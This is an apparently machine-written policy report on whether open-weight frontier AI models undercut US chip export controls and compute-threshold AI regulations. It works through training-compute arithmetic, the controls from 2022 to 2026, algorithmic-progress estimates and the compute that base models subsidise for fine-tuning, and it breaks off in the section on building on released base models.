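# Open-weight frontier models as a way around chip export controls and frontier AI regulation

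## Chips, trained models and the rules at issue

Open-weight frontier models are artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of their time that anyone can download and run. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips developers use to train such models. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place duties on the developers of the largest ones. Critics of open release argue that downloadable models let people get around both the export controls and these laws.

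### How a developer makes and runs a model

Suppose a company trains a language model with 100 billion weights. (The figures in this example are invented, but realistic.) The weights are numbers in a very long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first.

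The first and usually the longest phase is pretraining. The company runs 20 trillion tokens of web pages, books and computer code through the model. At each token, a program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, works out what small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. This takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the corrections, so the whole run takes about 6 × 100 billion weights × 20 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That total is the model's training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

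The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the chip most developers wanted in 2023 and 2024. It can do about 10^15 such operations a second. In a large run the chips reach perhaps 40% of that, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. One H100 would take about 950 years to train this model, but with 4,000 of them the company finishes in about three months.

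The company now has a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable product. The company fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, then lets it attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well, a method called reinforcement learning. Post-training has usually taken far less computation than pretraining, though developers have been spending more on it.

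When training ends, the company has a file of 100 billion numbers, called weights. At two bytes each, they take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. To use the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of a server with several AI chips and enters a question. The chips then do roughly two operations per weight for each token of the answer. This process, called inference, does not change the weights, but anyone who has the file can also resume training where the company left off.

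If the company keeps the file on its own servers and lets others use the model through an app or a programming interface, the model is closed. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT models work this way. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut users off. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for everyone at short notice, after the US government required licences for foreign users, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). If the company publishes the file, the model is open-weight, whether or not the training data and code come with it, and no one can recall the copies. A current example is Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and was announced on 16 July 2026, with the full weights due by 27 July. They add that American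 companies such as Meta pioneered this kind of release and that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead it.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers to a large number of questions. This is called distillation, and it works on closed models too because it needs only their outputs. An open-weight model gives the competitor more information per question, because the competitor can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. The competitor can also run the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot see or stop the distillation.

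### Chip controls from 2022 to the H200

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out which exports need a licence. The rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. BIS justified it by citing human rights abuses and China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction.

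A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stated explicitly that AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. The rule extended the licence requirement to many more countries, to catch chips on their way to China through third parties. It also covered companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate, and set a presumption of denial for them, meaning that the bureau refuses a licence unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception. Its revised performance limits caught the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia had been selling to China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay just below the new limits.

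In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the new rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI. The Biden administration's last step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

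From there the line is less straight. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, which stopped sales, and in July it reversed course and said that it would grant the licences. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far stronger chip, which has the H100's processor and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips of the H200's class it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, on conditions:

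- Exports may not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places.

BIS defines the class as chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, starts well above the limit, with a TPP of 36,000 for the B200.

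American permission alone did not bring many chips into China. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, also limited imports. It let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

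Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each and that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the revenue, since $2.4 billion spread over that many chips is $4,000 each, a fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never granted the request, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

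### The rule on remote access

All these controls concerned who receives a chip. A company that may not buy chips can still rent time on someone else's, and BIS had itself advised that a firm offering computing capacity as a service falls outside the EAR, because it ships nothing to the customer. So Chinese companies rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ranks of importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold the computing power on to China, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) tells the story. (Some of the chips probably went on to China themselves.)

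In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule against this practice. An interim final rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments, and this one did so on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

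Its central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies from Macau, or from China and some twenty other places under a US arms embargo. The limit equals 758 H100s or H200s, according to the National Law Review, or 334 B200s. With 758 H100s instead of 4,000, the company in the example above would need about 15 months for its pretraining run. The limit therefore allows a good deal of research and inference, but not training a frontier model at a competitive pace in any one data centre.

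Several details make the provision broader than its numerical limit alone would. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. A change of customers counts as a new transfer, so an operator that already has its chips needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Operators that were doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to the Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Sellers must obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, and if the data centre cannot or will not supply them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. The preamble also covers indirect access, where a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The only notable exemption is for systems that only rank and recommend products or content,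 such as those of online shops.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but other law firms' summaries list only the first five countries. The rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that BIS has not cleared. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's control on model weights.

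It is unclear whether all of this will hold up legally. BIS had earlier lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS has also declared that its 2023 wording, which covers chips exported "for an entity" from China, already applied wherever such a company was the buyer or took more than half of a data centre's computing power. That reading suggests that companies that interpreted the wording more narrowly have been breaking the law for three years.

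As of December 2026 the position is this:

| Way to get computing power from advanced US-controlled chips | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| A user in China buys H200-class chips from the United States | Needs a licence; BIS decides case by case, on conditions |
| A user in China buys stronger chips, such as Blackwell | Needs a licence; presumption of denial |
| A Chinese-owned company buys chips for use in another country | Needs a licence; presumption of denial |
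| Chinese companies rent more than 12 million TPP from a data centre outside the United States | The chips need a licence; BIS decides case by case |
| Chinese companies rent less than that | No licence under the new provision, but BIS applies its 2023 rule if they take more than half of the data centre's computing power |
| Chinese companies rent from a data centre inside the United States | Outside the text of the new rule, since no one has exported the chips |

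### Duties above a compute threshold

The laws of the European Union, California and New York focus on the finished model and the company that trained it. They require developers of the most capable models to take steps such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, all three use training compute as a stand-in. Each sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the law presumes that a model calls for these duties. This measure appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training begins from the size of the model and the amount of training text, as in the multiplication above.

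The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the two American states set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. The example model, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would be just above the European threshold and far below the American one. Its developer would need more than 33,000 H100s, instead of 4,000, to reach 10^26 in the same three months.

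## The argument that open release undoes chip controls

Chip controls make it harder to train a model, and an open release hands out a model that someone has already trained. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, drew a blunt conclusion from this: open models were "negating the effectiveness of chip export controls", because a Chinese laboratory has no need to train a large model that it can download. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

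1. Chip controls deny a rival advanced AI capability, or delay it, by denying the rival training compute.
2. A model's weights carry the result of the compute that went into training it.
3. Someone who downloads the weights can use them and build on them.
4. The recipient could not soon have had an equivalent model in some other way.
5. What the recipient gains matters strategically, for example to its armed forces, its intelligence services or its economy.

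The conclusion is that whoever publishes the weights of a frontier model gives the rival back what the controls withheld.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. For example, a rival gains little from the weights if it lacks the hardware to run them, however much they cost to train, and it gains only a few weeks if it was about to finish an equally good model of its own.

The fullest official statement of this argument is in a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* warned that open weights could "undercut the aims of U.S. chip controls", since rival states could have models of similar quality without investing as much in hardware. It also expected that companies could put the money they saved on training into products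 and marketing, governments could put it into talent or other technologies, and engineers could study the model and apply what they learned to their own. But NTIA did not know how much open models add to a rival's military research.

That uncertainty is largely about premise 4. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to think about it, in a model of open release in general. Suppose a rival that cannot download a model has a constant chance of getting something as good by other means, such as training its own, stealing the weights or waiting for another country's release. Call the yearly rate λ. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that the rival still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to the rival, releasing it today leaves the rival better off after t years by an average of

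q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated adversary has a λ of 0.95, which means an average wait of just over a year. The adversary's expected gain from the release is 39% of q after one year and 6% after three. With an average wait of two and a half years, the figures would be 67% and 30%. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them. Still, the formula implies that open release does the most damage to controls that otherwise work well, because publication adds little if smuggling and theft already let a rival catch up within months.

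### Three aims of chip controls

Whether a release undoes the controls also depends on what the controls are for. They can have at least three aims:

- **Denial:** the rival never gets the capability.
- **Delay:** the rival gets it later than it otherwise would.
- **Limiting scale:** the rival has the capability but cannot use it widely, because every running copy of a model needs chips.

Denial is the hardest to achieve. Scharre estimated that by 2027 a laboratory confined to older, export-compliant chips would pay about ten times as much for training, if the controls worked perfectly. But better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight to nine months. At that rate, a tenfold cost increase would disappear in about 28 months, which fits Scharre's conclusion that restricted laboratories would reach any given level two to three years behind the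 frontier. The controls might prevent such a laboratory from ever leading, but they would only delay its access to any particular capability.

Suppose an American company finishes the best model in the world and publishes the weights the same day. A Chinese laboratory using only permitted chips would have needed 28 months to train an equally good model. Instead, it has the weights by the next morning and is running the model after a few weeks of setting up servers, so the chip controls have failed to either deny or delay its access to this model.

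A year later the company finishes a better model and keeps it closed, which puts the laboratory behind again. The laboratory gained no chips from the download, so it must catch up on the hardware it has. It can start from the published model instead of from random weights, which shortens the delay. The delay would disappear only if someone published every new frontier model as soon as it was ready.

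Of the limits that chip controls impose, the limit on scale best survives open release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has 80,000 chips that can run the model and each copy needs eight. China can then run 10,000 copies at once, while an American company with 800,000 chips can run 100,000. Open release makes each Chinese copy more capable but doesn't let China run more of them. This limit matters for uses that take many copies, such as serving hundreds of millions of people or reading their messages. It matters much less to a team that needs a handful of copies to look for flaws in an enemy's software.

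The limit does loosen somewhat, because chips that the laboratory would have used for training can now run copies. *China's use of open-source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026) describes a paper by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission says open models reduce the compute needed for a useful deployment, so Chinese manufacturers can use them widely and collect valuable industrial data. It thinks chip controls are poorly suited to preventing this. Still, according to Tech Policy Press, chips are scarce enough that Chinese startups find it hard to serve their users while also training their next models.

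People who say that open release undermines chip controls may mean that it makes the controls pointless (the strong claim) or that it removes part of their effect (the weak claim). The five premises support only the weak claim. Even if a company publishes the world's best model on its first day, the controls still limit scale and some of the delay to the next model remains. The strong claim would be true only for someone whose sole aim was to keep that one model out of China, and for everyone else the question is how much of the effect is lost.

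### Smuggling, renting and distillation

Open release is one of several ways around the controls, and the others would remain even if every developer kept its weights closed. One is smuggling chips. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the US Justice Department broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, more than the company in the earlier example needed for its whole training run. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, the practice the November 2026 rule targets. Smuggled and rented chips both supply computing power, so they weaken all three aims, including the limit on scale.

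Distillation is closer to open release because it transfers abilities rather than hardware, but the imitator still needs compute to train a model, which is usually weaker than the original. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote on 27 July 2026 that distillation lets China "partially evade chip bans" and can bring it within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The original developer has typically not agreed to distillation, whereas an open release is the developer's choice and provides the complete model.

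A single model can involve both distillation and open release. According to The Next Web, the White House claims that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's models. If that is true, Moonshot acquired the abilities from an American model through distillation, then made them available to everyone else by releasing K3 openly. A ban on American open-weight releases would not have prevented this, since Fable is closed.

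### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, phrased his conclusion as the strong claim, but his advice fits the weak one. He expected limits on compute to slow the spread of capabilities but not stop it, and thought the limits would work better if certain trained models were also under export controls.

Two months later Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to that effect, the ENFORCE Act. In the committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*, he said that the government could keep critical hardware from hostile armies but lacked equally clear tools for "the AI systems themselves". When the committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, he described it as a way to control closed systems without "affecting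 open-source models", according to the committee. But civil liberties and open-technology groups warned in a letter of 21 May, published by the ACLU (2024), that the Commerce Department could use the bill to "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems.

By November McCaul himself was applying the bill to open models. Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. McCaul said the ENFORCE Act was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*.

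That article then rejects his case, in effect by denying premise 4. The model in question was the first Llama, from early 2023, and by late 2024 China had many models of its own that matched or surpassed American ones. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, from early 2025, argues that another open model adds little for a state like China, which may already have powerful closed models, while smaller states and non-state groups may depend on open models much more.

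R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) goes further, arguing that restricting a model does not contain the capability. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results by running older open-weight models in parallel. But a supporter of restrictions could cite the same episode against open release, since the firms relied on models that other developers had published.

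Other opponents of restrictions accept much of the argument but think restrictions would do more harm than good. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, also from 2026, grants that export controls "may buy time" but not that they can still decide who leads in AI. On this view, restricting American open models would send the rest of the world to Chinese ones. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) wrote in August 2026 that limits on chip sales give American companies "a handful of years". She still considers compute the deciding factor in the race and wants the United States to build more of it. Despite NTIA's warnings, its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* also recommended against restricting open weights.

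The most prominent defence of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July whose many signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It cites the benefits for competition, customer control and security research, and warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas, but it does not mention chip controls.

Amodei did not sign it. He wants tighter chip controls but opposes a ban on open-weight models. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he says it is "irrelevant" to that fear whether the models have open weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. This is a reply to people who want to ban Chinese open models, but it does not settle whether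 an American company would weaken the controls he supports by publishing a frontier model.

In 2024 the debate was entirely about American weights reaching China. By mid-2026 the open models that worried Washington were Chinese, which changes what premise 4 requires. An American company would give China very little by publishing a model no better than Kimi K3. The original argument would fully apply only if the company published a clearly better model.

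### The parallel argument about frontier regulation

Critics of open release make a similar argument about the laws of the European Union, California and New York. It has three premises:

- **A.** Frontier rules place their duties on an identifiable developer.
- **B.** A downloaded copy escapes that developer's control.
- **C.** Copies of models near the frontier are available to download.

It follows that people who want near-frontier capabilities without the developer's safeguards can have them, whatever the rules require of the developer.

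Hardly anyone disputes premise B. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that users can easily remove a model's safety measures. On premise A, Gomes finds that rules based on training compute suit the companies that train the largest models but do little to constrain people who adapt and run smaller downloaded ones. On premise C, Sharma reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier.

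The licence requirement that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models in June 2026 was an export control, not a safety law, but it shows how restricting some models can make open-weight ones more attractive. Lawfare calls it the first US export control on an AI model as opposed to chips. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download, and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight, so the restriction did not create this alternative, but it did give users a reason to try it. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute.

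Either argument can hold without the other. An American company could test a frontier model thoroughly, report the results to regulators and then publish the weights. It would have met most of its duties under the frontier rules, but a rival state would still have a model that the chip controls were meant to keep from it. The release of Kimi K3 is nearly the reverse case. It gave China nothing that a Chinese company did not already have, but it made a near-frontier model available to users in Paris and Sacramento, while the developer accountable for it is in Beijing.

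## What a released model carries over from the chips that trained it

Premise 2 of the argument was that a model's weights carry the result of the compute used to train it. That compute is the weights' embodied compute. Anyone who has the weights file benefits from it without having to repeat the training.

### The standard estimate

For a language model, the usual estimate is the one behind the example in the first section:

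training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

As in that example, the 6 consists of two operations for the prediction and four for the corrections. For the prediction, the model multiplies each weight by a number that comes from the text so far and adds the product to a running sum. For the corrections, the training program works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and makes two calculations, each of which takes a multiplication and an addition per weight. The first finds how much each weight contributed to the error, so that the program can correct the weight. The second finds how much each of the layer's inputs contributed, so that the program can pass the error back to the layer before.

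The formula leaves out computation that involves no weights, mainly attention, the step in which the model compares the tokens of a passage with one another. The omission usually makes little difference. For training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a passage of 8,192 tokens, Nvidia gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP and the formula gives 1.99 × 10^16, about 8% less.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Much of each layer consists of separate blocks, called "experts", and a small part of the model picks a few of them for each token. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters, the ones the model uses for a single token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Using the larger number would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 18, so a model's file size is a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

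### Repeating Meta's run

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is no longer near the frontier, but Meta described its training in unusual detail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and that Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's total. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, each doing around 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of the chip's peak.

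Meta reports that training this model took 30.84 million H100-hours. The press sometimes gives a figure of 39.3 million, which includes two smaller models. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 26 million hours. The other 4.5 million or so presumably went to interruptions and later stages of training.

Now suppose a laboratory has 2,048 comparable chips, the number DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model. To repeat Meta's run, it would need

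30.84 million hours ÷ 2,048 = 15,059 hours, or 1.7 years

At two bytes per weight, the finished model is an 810-gigabyte file. Downloading it at one gigabit per second takes an hour and 48 minutes.

So premise 2 is directly true of this model. For some models, the formula understates what the weights carry. Distillation, for instance, passes part of a large model's training on to a small one, but the formula counts only the small model's own run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute.

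### What the file leaves out

Meta released the paper and the weights of the 405B model before and after post-training, but not the 15.6 trillion training tokens or the system that trained the model. Preparing the tokens was a large project. Meta wrote its own software to extract text from web pages, removed duplicate URLs, documents and lines, and trained classifiers to select good text, some of them on labels generated by its older model, Llama 2. The final mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. The paper gives these proportions, but anyone who wanted a similar dataset would still have to build it.

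Meta chose both the data mix and the size of the model by experiment. To choose the size, it trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, about 1/3,800 of the compute used in the final run. It then extrapolated from a curve fitted to the results, which suggested a model of 402 billion parameters. Someone who downloads the model benefits from that result. But the curve describes Meta's data and methods, so a laboratory that wants to train a larger model on other data would have to repeat much of the series.

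Training a frontier model would also require people who can keep a large cluster running. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the training job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to make major interventions only three times because Meta had automated the rest. Downloading the weights doesn't give anyone this skill, although the paper explains some of it.

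Experiments and failed runs also account for most of laboratories' spending on R&D computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used for AI. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, while the figure for OpenAI is Epoch AI's estimate.

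| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To get the last column, Denain and Wu estimated how many chip-hours each released model took and multiplied them by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, Meta's run would have cost $46 million to $93 million. The shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on a family of video models whose training compute is uncertain, and would be about 12% without them. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they make up a smaller share of operations than of spending.

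A released model carries more than a tenth of its developer's research effort. The successful experiments shaped the data, size and settings of the final run, so the weights also contain their benefit. A recipient lacks the record of which alternatives failed and by how much, which it would need to plan a better model.

It might need less of that record than the pioneer did. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn from others what works, so it should be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's figure fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from only three companies. Both Chinese companies spent far more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they learned from open models and published papers did not let them skip the experiments.

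### How fast embodied compute loses value

Weights don't wear out. Llama 3.1 405B works exactly as well today as it did in July 2024. But as Scharre's estimate already assumed, better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year, then replacing a model that took C operations to train will, after t years, take

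C ÷ g^t

Nobody knows g precisely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for pretraining halved every 8.4 months. That makes g about 2.7. The same paper gets a similar 3.2 from the falling prices of open-weight models after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

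Newer estimates tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, they used three generations of Llama models. Meta had trained several sizes in each generation by the same recipe, so the differences between sizes showed how much extra compute improves capability. They attributed the frontier improvement that compute could not explain to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the factor is 4 using Llama 2 and 20 using Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

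*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the minimum compute needed to reach a given score falls once some model has reached it. This is closer to the question that matters for chip controls. Scher drew a trend line for each of a dozen capability levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The individual lines ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, and a critic in the comments said this suggested the method is unreliable. Commenters also noted that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which makes later models that use less compute look better than they are. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true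 figure is between 2 and 200.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the benchmark study's lead author, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI and guessed a rate of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy". *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, still gives the range as 3 to 60.

If methods improve quickly enough, the laboratory with 2,048 chips can match Meta's model sooner by waiting before it starts training. At threefold progress a year, its quickest plan is to wait about seven months after Meta's release and then train for eleven. That takes 18 months in total, compared with 20 and a half if it starts training on the day of the release. The table repeats this calculation for other rates, and assumes that the laboratory learns of each improvement as soon as anyone makes it.

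| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate it corresponds to | Compute to match Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2026 | Shortest time to match it on 2,048 H100s, from July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Older studies, and the lower part of the safety report's range | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 18 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 months |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 12 months |
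| 16-fold | Scher's median | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 11 months |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 months |

The head start that the download gives therefore varies much less than the estimates do. Between the first row and the last, the yearly rate rises 20-fold, but the head start only halves. The compute needed two years later varies far more. On the same 2,048 chips, the run would then take ten weeks at the lowest rate in the table and about four hours at the highest.

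A laboratory with few chips may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Earlier work had estimated the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times, but at small scale they could account for less than 100 times. They argue that most of the rest comes from innovations that save more compute as training runs grow. The largest is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

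If Gundlach and colleagues are right, released weights stay valuable longest for the recipients with the least computing power, the ones chip controls have hit hardest. That supports the critics of open release. But their experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated from there to 10^23. They also didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for much of the progress. Some of the best training data is now text written by stronger models, and a laboratory can benefit from it without a huge training run of its own.

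### A product without its factory

An open release gives a rival a very good model, but chip export controls may still keep it from training next year's.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a company with a tenth of its competitors' compute probably could not keep up by having better ideas, copying theirs, or training on their models' outputs. The competitors can hire good researchers and copy ideas too. Even if the company understood a new model's methods on the day of release, it would need perhaps three more months for a training run, while its competitors kept improving their models. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps most and might reduce the gap several times over, though probably not tenfold. Some companies do face a gap this large, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

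Anyone who has a released model's weights can copy them to as many machines as can run them, so the supply of chips still limits the number of working copies. They can also train the model further or distil it, which means training other models on its outputs. DeepSeek did this with R1 and smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of training needs around 4 billion tokens of text, about 1/3,900 of what Meta used to pretrain Llama.

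The comparison also leaves out better training methods, which reduce the compute needed to match old weights but also let old chips train better models. In 2024, 16,384 H100s could train Llama 3.1 405B in 78 days. If methods improve only threefold a year, by 2026 the same chips could, in the same time, train a model that would have taken nine times as much compute with 2024 methods, while a laboratory that had only downloaded the weights would still have Llama 3.1 405B.

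## Building on someone else's base model

Whoever downloads Llama 3.1 405B doesn't have to leave it as it is. Premise 3 of the argument was that recipients can build on released weights as well as use them. Usually they take a base model that someone else pretrained and continue training it on their own data. The training cost they avoid this way is the pretraining subsidy. If the base took B operations to train and the recipient adds A, the subsidy, as a share of all the compute in the final model, is

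B ÷ (B + A)

The same formula works with chip-hours or money, as long as A and B are in the same unit.

### A light fine-tune and a reinforcement-learning run

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made a model called Alpaca by training the smallest version of Meta's first Llama, with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. The training took three hours on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, or 24 chip-hours. Meta had used 82,432 A100-hours to pretrain the Llama model, so it supplied 99.97% of the 82,456 chip-hours that went into Alpaca.

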